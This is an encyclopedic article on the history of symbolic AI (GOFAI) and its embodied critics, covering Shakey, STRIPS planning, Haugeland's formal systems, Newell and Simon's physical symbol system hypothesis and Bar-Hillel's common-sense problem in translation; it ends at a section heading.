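# Good old-fashioned AI and its embodied critics: the dispute over internal representation in the 1980s and 1990s

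## Symbolic AI before the dispute

Artificial intelligence became a named field of research in 1956, at a six-week summer workshop that John McCarthy organised at Dartmouth College. For about thirty years afterwards, most researchers in the field assumed that thinking is the manipulation of internal symbols that describe the world. The philosopher John Haugeland named this view "Good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985. By then it had opponents in several disciplines. Some argued that symbols inside a machine could never amount to understanding, and others that much intelligent behaviour needs no internal description of the world. Defenders of the view responded, and the dispute continued through the 1990s.

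### The terms

A symbol is a token that stands for something and can be combined with other tokens by a program, using rules that depend only on their form. The string BOX1 in a computer's memory is a symbol if the program uses it to stand for a particular box. The string does not resemble a box, and the program would run just as well if a programmer replaced it everywhere with G47.

An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. For example, the statement AT(BOX1, b) means "box 1 is at place b", and it becomes false when somebody carries the box away. A world model is a collection of such representations that describes the system's surroundings and that the system uses to decide what to do. The dispute is partly about what more a state needs to count as a representation.

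Search means trying sequences of possible moves until one reaches the goal. With ten moves available at every step, there are a million sequences six steps long, so practical programs use rules of thumb, or heuristics, to pick the promising ones. Planning is a search through actions the system might take, done in the model before the system acts.

In *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) described the field's standard view that an intelligent skill has two parts. A knowledge base stores statements about some domain, and an inference engine, a fairly simple general program, draws conclusions from them. On this view, the engine can stay the same from task to task, so the difference between troubleshooting a circuit and understanding a sentence lies in the knowledge. Engineers turned this idea into products called expert systems. They interviewed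 specialists and wrote down what they learned as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on blood infections, had several hundred of these rules.

A connectionist network, by contrast, consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another, and it learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. No programmer writes its rules, and it doesn't have to store a statement like AT(BOX1, b) in any single place. Such networks are also AI, and Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, calls it a mistake to use "AI" only for the symbolic kind.

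### Shakey and its model of the world

Shakey, a mobile robot that the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California developed from 1966 to 1972, best shows the symbolic approach at work. The Computer History Museum, in *Shakey*, counts it as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It was a motorised cart the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, an optical range-finder and touch-sensitive "cat-whiskers". A large computer controlled it by radio. It was called Shakey because the camera shook when the cart moved.

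The Shakey project's ground rules, reprinted with the technical reports in *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), included a decision, later controversial, to use an extensive environment even if its contents were simple. The team wrote in 1966 that this choice "forces us immediately to consider only methods for efficient internal representations". They took it as obvious that a large world required a stored description.

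The description consisted of statements in predicate calculus, a formal logic in which a predicate such as INROOM applies to named things. INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) meant that box 2 was in the room with the clock, and PUSHABLE(BOX2) meant that the robot could move it. Other entries gave the positions of walls and doors in feet, the robot's heading, and the probable error in its estimated location. For one set of experiments, the model began with 170 statements, a large number for the time.

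LOBLOC, one of Shakey's vision routines, turned a camera picture into a statement in the robot's model about where an object was. It was used for objects whose approximate position was already in the model. The routine pointed the camera at the expected spot and took a picture. From the model it calculated where the wall should meet the floor in the image, and it erased everything above that line to remove baseboards and door frames. It then divided the rest into regions and scored each one on area, outline, brightness and height in the picture to decide which was the floor. Among the floor's neighbours it chose the regions most likely to be faces of the object. Finally, it traced the edge where those faces met the floor, found the corners, converted them into floor coordinates on the assumption that the object was standing on the floor, and added the coordinates to the model.

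So even vision started from the model. LOBLOC required the robot's own position to within about a foot, and it performed one narrow task. The control program never used a general analysis of a scene.

### How STRIPS planned

Shakey's planner was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson. It represented each action by a precondition, which must be true before the action, a delete list of statements that the action makes false or doubtful, and an add list of statements that it makes true. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, give this description of pushing, where ATR(m) means that the robot is at place m:

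- push(k, m, n): push object k from place m to place n
- Precondition: AT(k, m) and ATR(m)
- Delete list: AT(k, m), ATR(m)
- Add list: AT(k, n), ATR(n)

The two lists avoided a difficulty in an earlier SRI system by Cordell Green, which planned by logical proof alone. Green had to supply special axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as objects staying put when the robot drives elsewhere. After every move, the program might then have to prove again that a box was still where it had been. This difficulty is the narrow form of the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, listed only the changes and assumed that everything else stays the same. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, called their own solution "vague and flawed", though it served most planning research for years.

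STRIPS borrowed its search method, means-ends analysis, from the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field. A theorem prover first tries to derive the goal from the model. If it fails, the unfinished proof shows which statements are missing. STRIPS then looks for an action whose add list would supply one of them, makes that action's precondition a new subgoal, and repeats until it reaches a precondition that already holds.

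In one example, three boxes are at places b, c and d, the robot is at a, and the goal is to have all three boxes at one place. The first attempt to prove the goal fails, but STRIPS can continue the proof by choosing b, where box 1 already stands. The statements AT(BOX2, b) and AT(BOX3, b) are then missing from the model. Pushing can add such statements, so STRIPS considers push(BOX2, m, b), with the starting place m still open. Box 2 is at c, so m must be c, and the robot must be there too. Going from a to c would put it there, and the precondition for that action, ATR(a), is already in the model. STRIPS applies both actions to the model and deals with box 3 in the same way, which gives a plan of four steps.

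| Step | Precondition | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(a, c) | ATR(a) | ATR(a) | ATR(c) |
| push(BOX2, c, b) | AT(BOX2, c), ATR(c) | AT(BOX2, c), ATR(c) | AT(BOX2, b), ATR(b) |
| goto(b, d) | ATR(b) | ATR(b) | ATR(d) |
| push(BOX3, d, b) | AT(BOX3, d), ATR(d) | AT(BOX3, d), ATR(d) | AT(BOX3, b), ATR(b) |

Box 1 appears nowhere in the table. Its entry survives from beginning to end because no delete list mentions it.

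Green's program had not solved this version of the problem. On a more realistic version, with rooms, doors and a light switch in the model, STRIPS took 66 seconds of computing time, about 50 of them proving theorems. It did less well when the task was to turn on the light. In its plan, the robot needlessly climbs onto a box and off again before pushing the box to the switch and climbing back on. STRIPS could include these actions in a plan even though the real Shakey could not climb boxes or work switches.

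### Carrying the plan out

The robot's wheels slipped and boxes slid off its pushbar, so the result of an action often differed from the predicted one. A separate program, PLANEX, supervised execution. For each point in the plan, it had a list of statements that had to be true for the remaining steps to work. After every action, it checked these lists from the end of the plan backwards and carried out the latest step whose conditions held. It could therefore skip a step that had unexpectedly become unnecessary or repeat one that had failed. It returned the problem to STRIPS only when none of the lists held. However, PLANEX checked the lists against the model and made no allowance for faulty sensor readings.

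One experiment tested whether Shakey could recover from a surprise. The robot's task was to block a doorway with box 2, which meant crossing a "mystery room" whose contents were not in its model. The experimenters put an extra box in front of the door on the far side of that room. According to the plan of the experiment, which Nilsson says the team later carried out and filmed, a vision routine would detect the obstruction, measure it, name it BOX3 and record the door as blocked. PLANEX could then reuse the same general plan with different rooms filled in and send the robot round another way. This answers the charge that planners cannot cope with the unexpected, but only in part, because the designers had already provided a vocabulary for boxes and blocked doors.

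### Sense, model, plan, act

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and the approach's best-known critic from within engineering, named this pattern the "sense-model-plan-act framework". The robot senses its surroundings, builds a model of them, plans in the model and then acts. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) identified the framework in Shakey and two other early robots, the Stanford Cart and Hilare in Toulouse. He objected that once the model existed, the planner could ignore the actual world.

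The label fits Shakey's upper levels better than its lower ones. The cart stopped by reflex when the pushbar lost contact with a box, and it would not move while a whisker was touching something, unless a program overrode the reflex. Its routines for pushing and for moving from place to place ran in loops that tested conditions and selected the next movement accordingly. SRI's researchers compared these routines to an animal's instincts. But the planner determined what the robot would do and in what order.

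The rooms made the planner's job much easier. SRI furnished them with specially built blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. Even overhead lighting and pale walls almost eliminated shadows, the floor tiles had no markings that the camera was expected to detect, and a dark moulding showed where the wall began. The texture of the tiles still set off false alarms at steep camera angles. The team acknowledged these limits and described its first step towards general vision as "very small indeed".

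STRIPS also simplified time. It assumed that only one action happens at once, that actions are effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changes unless the robot changes it. The main exception in practice was what Brooks calls a "gremlin", an experimenter who secretly moved a block, usually once in a run of many hours. In *Shakey the robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that "on a very good day" Shakey could form and execute a block-pushing plan over a period of hours.

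### Why the approach dominated, and what changed

Brooks explains the dominance of symbolic AI largely by the computers of the time. Alan Turing suggested in 1948 that research should begin with games and codebreaking, because they need little contact with the outside world. At Dartmouth, Newell and Simon presented the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems by searching a tree of subgoals, and search became the field's main tool. McCarthy's programming language Lisp then made search programs far shorter, and faster machines kept improving the results. Academic ties also played a part. By Brooks's account, a large share of North American AI researchers as late as 1991 had studied under McCarthy, Newell, Simon or Marvin Minsky, or under one of their former students.

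This history comes from a critic, and it makes the approach sound more accidental than it was. In a passage that Kirsh quotes, Nilsson argued that a machine can use an explicit statement for purposes its designer never foresaw, and that such a statement is easier to change than knowledge buried in a program. Fikes and Nilsson had a similar reason for building a planner. A designer can write only a finite number of routines in advance, and a task just beyond their reach requires a new combination of them.

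By the mid-1980s confidence had weakened. Expert systems made money in narrow jobs, such as configuring computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation, but they were brittle. A case slightly outside the rules could produce an absurd answer without warning, and large rule sets were expensive to maintain. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to write down the common sense that such programs lacked. Funding rose and fell. Britain cut its support after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, and the United States tightened its funding soon afterwards. Japan's Fifth Generation programme set off a new round of spending in 1982, but the market for specialised Lisp computers collapsed in 1987.

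Interest in neural networks revived in the same years. It had faded after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what the simplest networks could compute. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, which gave psychologists a working alternative to explicit rules. Roboticists had also begun to ask for machines that could keep up with a changing world, a shift Brooks dates to about 1984.

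### The parties and the timeline

The critics came from several fields. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle were philosophers. Dreyfus drew on the phenomenology of Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and Searle drew on the philosophy of mind and language. Brooks came from robotics, and Philip Agre and David Chapman came from AI itself. Lucy Suchman was an anthropologist who studied people using office machines. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, the computer scientist Randall Beer and developmental psychologists such as Esther Thelen argued for a dynamical systems approach. Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Nilsson were on the other side of the dispute, though they disagreed among themselves about how much of the mind was logic.

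Kirsh sorted the research programmes of 1990 by their assumptions. Logicists, who wanted to state common knowledge in formal logic, held that one could study reasoning apart from perception, movement and learning. Researchers on Soar, a programme associated with Newell, also set perception and movement aside, but they made learning central and sought one architecture for all of cognition. Connectionists denied that thought is language-like and disagreed about whether it needs a body. The "moboticists", Kirsh's word for Brooks's camp, rejected all these assumptions.

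The main events in order:

- 1965: Dreyfus attacks the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation.
- 1976: Newell and Simon state the physical symbol system hypothesis, that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.
- 1980: Searle publishes the Chinese room argument against machine understanding.
- 1984: The philosopher Daniel Dennett presents the frame problem as a puzzle about relevance in general.
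- 1985: Haugeland coins "GOFAI".
- 1986: Brooks describes a layered robot design that has no central world model.
- 1987: Suchman publishes *Plans and Situated Actions*; Agre and Chapman present Pengi, a program that plays a video game without planning ahead.
- 1990: The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad names the symbol grounding problem.
- 1991: Brooks's "Intelligence without representation" appears in the same journal volume as Kirsh's reply to it; Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch publish *The Embodied Mind*.
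- 1993: Alonso Vera and Simon argue that situated action is itself symbolic.
- 1995: Van Gelder offers the governor of a steam engine as a rival to the computer as a model of the mind.
- 1998: Van Gelder restates the case as "the dynamical hypothesis", and a journal prints it together with replies from across cognitive science.

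## GOFAI and the physical symbol system hypothesis

Haugeland introduced the name "GOFAI" in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. He tied it to a theory of how people think, which holds that a mind is an interpreted automatic formal system, so he meant something narrower than "AI that uses symbols".

### Formal systems

In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) compares a formal system to a game in which players move tokens according to rules. Defining such a system means specifying the tokens, the starting position and the legal moves in each position. In peg solitaire, for example, the board has 33 holes with a peg in every hole except the middle one, and the only legal move is to jump a peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the neighbour. Nothing outside the game affects it, every peg is definitely in a hole or not, and a player can check in a finite number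 of steps whether a move is legal. Haugeland calls a system with these properties digital.

Haugeland shows that peg solitaire can be played without pegs, using 33 dominoes and two baskets. Each domino carries a letter and a number that identify a hole on the board. A domino in the "start" basket corresponds to a hole with a peg, and one in the "finish" basket to an empty hole. All the dominoes begin in the start basket except D4, the middle hole. A move switches three consecutive dominoes, each into the opposite basket. It is legal when the middle domino and one of its neighbours are in the start basket and the other neighbour is in the finish basket. Switching D2, D3 and D4 at the beginning, for example, corresponds to jumping the peg at D2 over the one at D3 into the empty hole at D4. Systems that match like this, position for position and move for move, are formally equivalent. If thinking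 is a formal system, then neurons and electronic circuits could in principle run the same one.

An automatic formal system, such as a computer, is a physical device that makes the moves in a formal game by itself, like a chess set that plays without players. The rules usually allow several moves, so the machine also needs a way to choose one. A typical chess position offers 30 to 35 legal moves. Looking five full moves ahead would require examining about 10^15 sequences, and a forty-move game has about 10^120. Considering only three relevant moves at every turn would reduce the five-move search to 59,049 sequences. But no known rule picks out the relevant moves without sometimes missing a brilliant one, so programs rely on heuristics, which a machine can follow exactly but which don't guarantee a win.

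### The letter game

So far the tokens mean nothing. An interpretation assigns them meanings, and Haugeland used a puzzle to show what makes one interpretation better than another. In the 1985 book the tokens are fifteen letters, which the reader has to translate into the ten digits and the signs of arithmetic. The 1981 version works the same way, except that its tokens are the digits and signs themselves, stripped of their usual meanings. A machine prints strings such as 7 1 ÷ 9 2 ×, and the reader has to work out what they say. There are over a trillion ways to match fifteen tokens with fifteen meanings. Haugeland tries two:

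| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | + | − | × | ÷ | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | = | + | − | × | ÷ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Scheme B | = | ÷ | × | − | + | 0 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Applied to six of the machine's outputs, they give:

| Output | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
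| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| = 6 1 = 0 4 0 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| + 1 − 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

Scheme A produces strings that look like equations, but all of them are false. Haugeland calls this "arithmetic salad". Scheme B makes all six equations true, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the tokens had nothing to do with numbers. Scheme B also lets an observer predict the machine's output. If the next output begins 7 4 0 1, this means 9 − 6 = under scheme B, so the next token should be ×, which stands for three.

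The six strings don't settle which of the tokens + and 0 means 5 and which means 6. If + means 6 and 0 means 5, instead of the reverse, all six equations are still true. The fourth becomes 10 = 15 − 5 and the fifth becomes 6 = 4 + 7 − 5. The output that begins 7 4 0 1 would show which reading is right, because under the swapped meanings it begins 9 − 5 = and a different token should follow.

If the machine's rules never lead from true strings to false ones, a machine that starts with truths will print only truths, even though it responds only to the shapes of the tokens. In Haugeland's phrase, "the semantics will take care of itself". Ordinary conversation needs a looser test than truth, since questions and jokes are neither true nor false. An interpretation of conversation succeeds if the outputs make sense. The system should draw obvious conclusions, report correctly on what is in front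 of it, and give relevant answers. Haugeland knew of no satisfactory account of what making sense is, and thought this one of the deepest challenges for cognitive science.

### Haugeland's two claims

In the 1985 book Haugeland reduced GOFAI to two claims:

- People can deal with things intelligently because they can think about them reasonably. (This includes thinking they are not aware of.)
- Thinking about things reasonably is internal "automatic" symbol manipulation.

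They are separable, so it helps to call them the reasoning claim and the symbol claim.

The word "automatic" is meant to address an old difficulty. Applying a rule of reasoning correctly seems to require some understanding of the thoughts involved. If something inside the head does the understanding, it is a little person, or homunculus, whose thinking also needs explaining. A machine that responds only to the form of its tokens needs no homunculus. But what is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean, so it is unclear why the machine's operations should count as reasoning. McCarthy quoted Haugeland's statement of this puzzle in a draft *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence* (1987) and replied briefly. He compared the demand for attention to meanings to Lewis Carroll's story in which Achilles can never finish a proof because the tortoise wants every rule of inference written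 down as another premise. McCarthy argued that at some point the logic has to be part of the machinery.

A pocket calculator is an interpreted automatic formal system, but it isn't an example of GOFAI. It gets 15 from 7 + 8 by a fixed procedure on digits, and no step of that procedure amounts to thinking something over in light of what it knows. A machine that passed the Turing test, by conversing so well that a judge took it for a person, would not necessarily be GOFAI either. Its designers might somehow have stored a suitable reply for every possible conversation. It would then look up its answers, whereas a GOFAI system must reach them through steps of reasoning. McCarthy thought that anyone who denied intelligence to a machine able to pass for a person was using a "non-empirical criterion". His view is compatible with Haugeland's definition, since a machine could be intelligent without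 being GOFAI.

### Newell and Simon's hypothesis

Newell and Simon had made a related claim a decade earlier, in a lecture they gave on receiving the Turing Award and published in 1976. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains expressions made up of symbols, together with processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. The definition depends on two notions:

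- Designation. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. BOX2 designated a box for Shakey because the robot could use the entry to find the box and push it.
- Interpretation. A system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. Shakey did this whenever it executed a step of a plan. (Haugeland uses the same word for something else, the assignment of meanings to tokens.)

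Newell and Simon also required that a symbol be able to designate any expression, that there be expressions for every process the machine can perform, and that the number of expressions it can hold be practically unlimited. Most general-purpose computers come close to meeting these requirements.

Designation entered computing through programming practice. Turing's theory had treated data as strings of ones and zeros. In list processing, which Newell and Simon date to 1956, a list could hold the address of another list, so one pattern in memory could designate another by giving access to it. They recalled colleagues who kept asking where the data were and found it strange that there were only symbols leading to other symbols. In this example, the thing designated is another structure in the same memory. Connecting a symbol to a box on the floor takes much more than a stored address, and critics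 later attacked the theory on this point.

Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent ..." Necessity means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. Sufficiency means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. They used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour that has the same scope as human action, serves the system's ends and adapts to its environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

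As evidence for sufficiency, Newell and Simon pointed to programs that researchers had written for tasks that seem to need intelligence, beginning with puzzles, games and scheduling and moving on to language, vision and hand-eye coordination. People judged the first chess programs successful if they made legal moves with some sign of purpose. Within ten or fifteen years, chess programs were competing with serious amateurs. Newell and Simon thought that the limits of the approach, if it had any, had not yet become apparent. But these were mostly separate programs for separate tasks, and the hypothesis is about general intelligence. Its wording also makes sufficiency hard to refute, because whenever a program fails, a defender can say that it was too small or organised the wrong way.

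To support the claim that intelligence requires a physical symbol system, Newell and Simon turned to psychology, because people are the intelligent systems we know best. Experimenters recorded people thinking aloud as they solved a problem, then tried to write a program that went through the same steps. Many of the basic mechanisms of the General Problem Solver came from such records. A match between the program and those records is therefore weak evidence until somebody tests the program on new people or new problems, and Newell and Simon did call for experiments to test the models. A bigger worry is that people can think aloud only about what they can put into words, so the method favours puzzles over tasks such as recognising a face or catching a ball.

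Newell and Simon also argued for the hypothesis from the lack of competitors. They considered behaviourism, which explained behaviour without appeal to inner thoughts, and Gestalt theory, which emphasised the perception of whole patterns. They thought neither school had shown that its mechanisms were enough to produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. Both were also vague enough for a sympathetic reader to restate them in terms of information processing and absorb them into the hypothesis. The argument weakened in the 1980s, when connectionists produced models as specific as any symbolic program. The ease of absorbing rivals also counts against the hypothesis, because a claim that can accommodate every alternative has little content.

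How much the hypothesis rules out depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* describes a loose reading on which every one and zero in a computer's memory or in the stream from a robot's sensors is a symbol, even if nobody can tell what it stands for. On this reading, the hypothesis amounts to little more than the claim that digital machinery can produce intelligence. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau objected that sufficiency is then "a given" for everyone except "a dualist or some other sort of mystic". Newell and Simon meant something stronger, because they required symbols to designate. They described the hypothesis as a specific claim about the architecture of intelligent systems, going beyond the general point that a universal machine can carry out any computation.

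Critics could attack either half of the hypothesis. A generally intelligent robot without symbols would refute necessity but not sufficiency. Brooks's work is a step in this direction, although none of the robots was anywhere near generally intelligent. Among attacks on sufficiency, Haugeland distinguishes the "hollow shell" argument, that a machine might behave perfectly and still not understand anything, from the "poor substitute" argument, that it will never behave that well. Searle's Chinese room is a hollow-shell argument. Such arguments don't contradict Newell and Simon's hypothesis, which is about intelligent action. Dreyfus's attack on the field was mostly a poor-substitute argument, the kind Haugeland expected to do better.

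The hypothesis overlaps with Haugeland's definition, but Haugeland's two claims are about people, while Newell and Simon's claim is about any generally intelligent system. Under their separate "heuristic search hypothesis," such a system solves problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them until one passes a test for being a solution.

The parties also disagreed about where the idea came from. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart traced it to rationalist philosophy, and in particular to Ludwig Wittgenstein's early view that the elements of a picture combine in the same way as the things they represent. In their account, Newell and Simon turned this view into an empirical claim and based a research programme on it. Newell and Simon acknowledged a debt to formal logic but credited most of the later steps to experience with computers. McCarthy also found it hard to see that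 the old philosophers had influenced the AI of his time.

### Cognitivism

Cognitivism is the broader thesis that intelligent behaviour comes from internal reasoning over representations. It does not specify what the reasoning is made of, so it is roughly Haugeland's reasoning claim without the symbol claim. In a 2006 interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland attributed cognitivism to Descartes and defined it as the thesis that people are essentially thinking things. Descartes was a cognitivist who could not have accepted GOFAI, because he held that the mind is not physical. A connectionist can also be a cognitivist, by holding that people reason with representations spread across a network.

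The physical symbol system hypothesis is weaker than cognitivism in one respect. Under the hypothesis, a generally intelligent system must be a symbol system, but some of its intelligent behaviour could be reflex rather than the result of reasoning.

Haugeland rejected cognitivism. He said the easiest counterexamples are skills such as knitting, riding a bicycle or eating with a knife and fork, which depend on the world here and now rather than on beliefs about it. A cognitivist can answer that the reasoning behind these skills is unconscious, which Haugeland's wording of the reasoning claim allows, but then needs evidence that the reasoning takes place. If Haugeland is right about skills, GOFAI fails along with cognitivism, because GOFAI includes the reasoning claim. Evidence against symbols alone would not refute cognitivism.

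### Hard cases

Whether expert systems such as MYCIN count as GOFAI depends on whether the word names a method or a theory of human thought. They look like typical examples, but Haugeland left such systems out of his book because they "make no pretense of developing or applying psychological principles". Boden distinguishes technological AI, which builds useful systems, from psychological AI, which tries to explain the mind, and uses "GOFAI" for the symbolic methods found in both. Conflating the two senses of the word causes much confusion, for instance when somebody takes the commercial troubles of expert systems as a refutation of a psychological theory.

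Newell and Simon counted chess programs, which search through the moves of a formal system, as evidence for the physical symbol system hypothesis. It is less obvious that searching and scoring amount to thinking reasonably. McCarthy's review discusses a similar program for checkers, written by Arthur Samuel. It scored a position by adding weighted numbers for features such as how many kings each side had and who controlled the centre, and it learned the weights by replaying masters' games.

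McCarthy gave an example of something Samuel's checkers program could not learn. A king can pin two of the opponent's ordinary pieces at the side of the board, because it will take whichever of them moves forward. If the pin lasts until all the other ordinary pieces have become kings, the pinning side has one more piece on the rest of the board, enough to force a win. A human player can easily learn this from a book, but the program could not, because the consequences might be thirty moves away and the advice didn't fit into its scoring formula. A programmer could have added this trick, but McCarthy wanted a program that could take advice from someone who knew nothing of its inner workings. Otherwise, he wrote, teaching it would be like "education by brain surgery". A program that only searches and scores satisfies the symbol claim, but it does very little of the reasoning that the reasoning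 claim is about.

McCarthy also wrote that there were no good programs for the board game go, because players must divide a position into parts and analyse them separately. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players without a hand-written procedure for dividing up the board. It combined trained neural networks with a search of possible moves, and only the search counts as GOFAI.

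Logic-based AI, such as Green's planner at SRI, fits the symbol claim more fully than any other approach. McCarthy, the main advocate of logic in AI, valued it for much the same engineering reason as Nilsson, that a machine can use a stated fact in ways no one foresaw. He compared this to the way people learn from writers who died long ago. McCarthy believed that human thinking is substantially computational, but held that AI doesn't depend on this being true. Some of the purest symbolic programs therefore came from a tradition whose founder was not offering a theory of the mind.

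Whether a neural network counts as a symbol system depends on the level at which it is described. Haugeland pointed out that one physical object can be several machines at once. A computer whose circuits manipulate ones and zeros may also be a Lisp machine because of the program it runs, and a chess machine because of a program written in Lisp. Similarly, if the units of a network together behave exactly like a system of symbols and rules, the network is a symbol system at that higher level and the units are its hardware. Some defenders of symbols said this about the brain, arguing from the systematic relations among human thoughts. If symbols and rules describe the network only approximately, it is not a symbol system at that level. Nearly all of today's neural networks, including language models, run as programs on digital computers, which manipulate symbols at a lower level. This doesn't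 make the networks GOFAI, because those symbols stand for connection strengths rather than for things like boxes or doors.

### Objections to the label

McCarthy changed his verdict on Haugeland's book while drafting his review. In the draft of 25 January 1987 he wrote that Haugeland had got the "very idea" of AI "essentially correct". He kept this opening in the draft of 8 February, but added the checkers example and complained that the book gave little picture of AI as a research activity. The draft of 6 March begins "Alas, John Haugeland has got the Very Idea wrong", though McCarthy still called the book excellent.

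McCarthy's conclusion had changed more than his reasons. His notes of 18 December 1986 already contain his central objection, that GOFAI rests on the theory that computation can produce intelligent behaviour, not on the theory that intelligence is computation. In March he added that Haugeland had treated AI as a branch of biology, concerned with how people think, when it is a branch of computer science, concerned with how a machine can achieve goals given limited information and computing power. He compared it to linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best value of a formula under a set of constraints, which works whether or not people do it in their heads. McCarthy also objected to Haugeland's neglect of mathematical logic, and thought it a mistake to leave out expert systems, since they showed what AI could and could not yet do.

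In a passage that McCarthy quoted, Haugeland argued that the only theoretical reason to take AI more seriously than clockwork fiction was the suggestion that our own minds work on computational principles. McCarthy's position did not depend on that suggestion being true. If hormones affected human decisions in an analogue way, through their quantities, he thought a programmer could add a digital simulation of them. He allowed that this would fail if the processes were too extensive to simulate economically. Haugeland had stressed the same limit in 1981, arguing that simulation works when a few equations capture what matters, and that nobody has such equations for the physiology of a rat given unfamiliar drugs.

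Haugeland and McCarthy also disagreed about what sort of claim GOFAI makes. Haugeland called it empirical, meaning that the facts could prove it wrong, while McCarthy said it was "more like an open mathematical conjecture". Newell and Simon shared Haugeland's view, calling their hypothesis "an empirical generalization and not a theorem". They also wrote that human beings show symbolic behaviour because they have the characteristics of a physical symbol system, which is the kind of claim about people that McCarthy thought AI could do without. McCarthy's objection accurately describes his own work but not that of Newell and Simon, which fits Haugeland's definition well.

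In 2015 the AI researcher Drew McDermott called GOFAI a myth. If he meant that nobody ever held the doctrine, the claim is too strong, because Newell and Simon published something close to it. The claim is more plausible as a complaint that the label implies a united school that never existed. McCarthy remembered the participants in the Dartmouth workshop as stubborn people who pursued the ideas they had arrived with and exchanged very few.

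Haugeland never withdrew the label, but he did give up on the programme. In 1981 he had written that it was not yet known whether everyday intelligence resembles chess and other well-defined tasks. In the interview with Pagondiotis he said that GOFAI had become bogged down and "then collapsed", and that the symbol-manipulation paradigm had been misguided. One of his reasons was that researchers had failed to get programs to find the relevant piece of common-sense knowledge, though he did not know whether any argument showed this to be impossible in principle. He gave more weight to the neglect of perception and skilled action, which he said GOFAI researchers had treated as mere interfaces to the symbol system because nobody had any serious idea how to build them. Shakey's team put a lot of effort into the robot's camera routines, so they had some grounds to object to this criticism. But the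 purpose of a routine like LOBLOC was to supply a statement to the planner, so the team did treat perception as an interface to the symbol system.

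## Common sense, relevance and the frame problem

Machine translation first showed how hard it is for a program to find the relevant common-sense knowledge. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a computer could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, replied that for some very simple sentences no amount of surrounding text would be enough.

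In Bar-Hillel's example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers pick the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could do the same, except by a trick that would fail on the next example. For instance, a program might translate "pen" as the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby. It would then translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

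Bar-Hillel's colleagues always answered that the machine should be given the missing knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because it would require a universal encyclopedia and because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences in the circumstances in which a person would. A few rules of arithmetic are enough to produce every such fact about the chairs, but it is hard to know which one to produce and when.

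Storing more facts makes this harder. Suppose the translation program has stored the sizes of boxes and pens, along with their colours, prices, materials and uses. In the interview with Pagondiotis, Haugeland asked how it would determine that size is the relevant fact. It could try combinations of facts until one settled the question, but a thousand facts form about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. A fixed rule that boxes belong in playpens doesn't help either, because if the previous sentence is "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen.

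McCarthy (1985) described a related weakness in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*. Most programs that worked, he explained, did so only because somebody had debugged their particular collection of facts. Adding another true statement could cause a program that had drawn only true conclusions to start drawing false ones.

Bar-Hillel did not know how often such sentences occur and was willing to believe that they are rare in scientific papers, so he recommended only that human editors correct the machine's output. His example shows that good translation needs knowledge of the world. His claim about every imaginable program goes further than his argument, which shows only that nobody in 1960 knew how to supply that knowledge in a usable form.

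### The narrow frame problem

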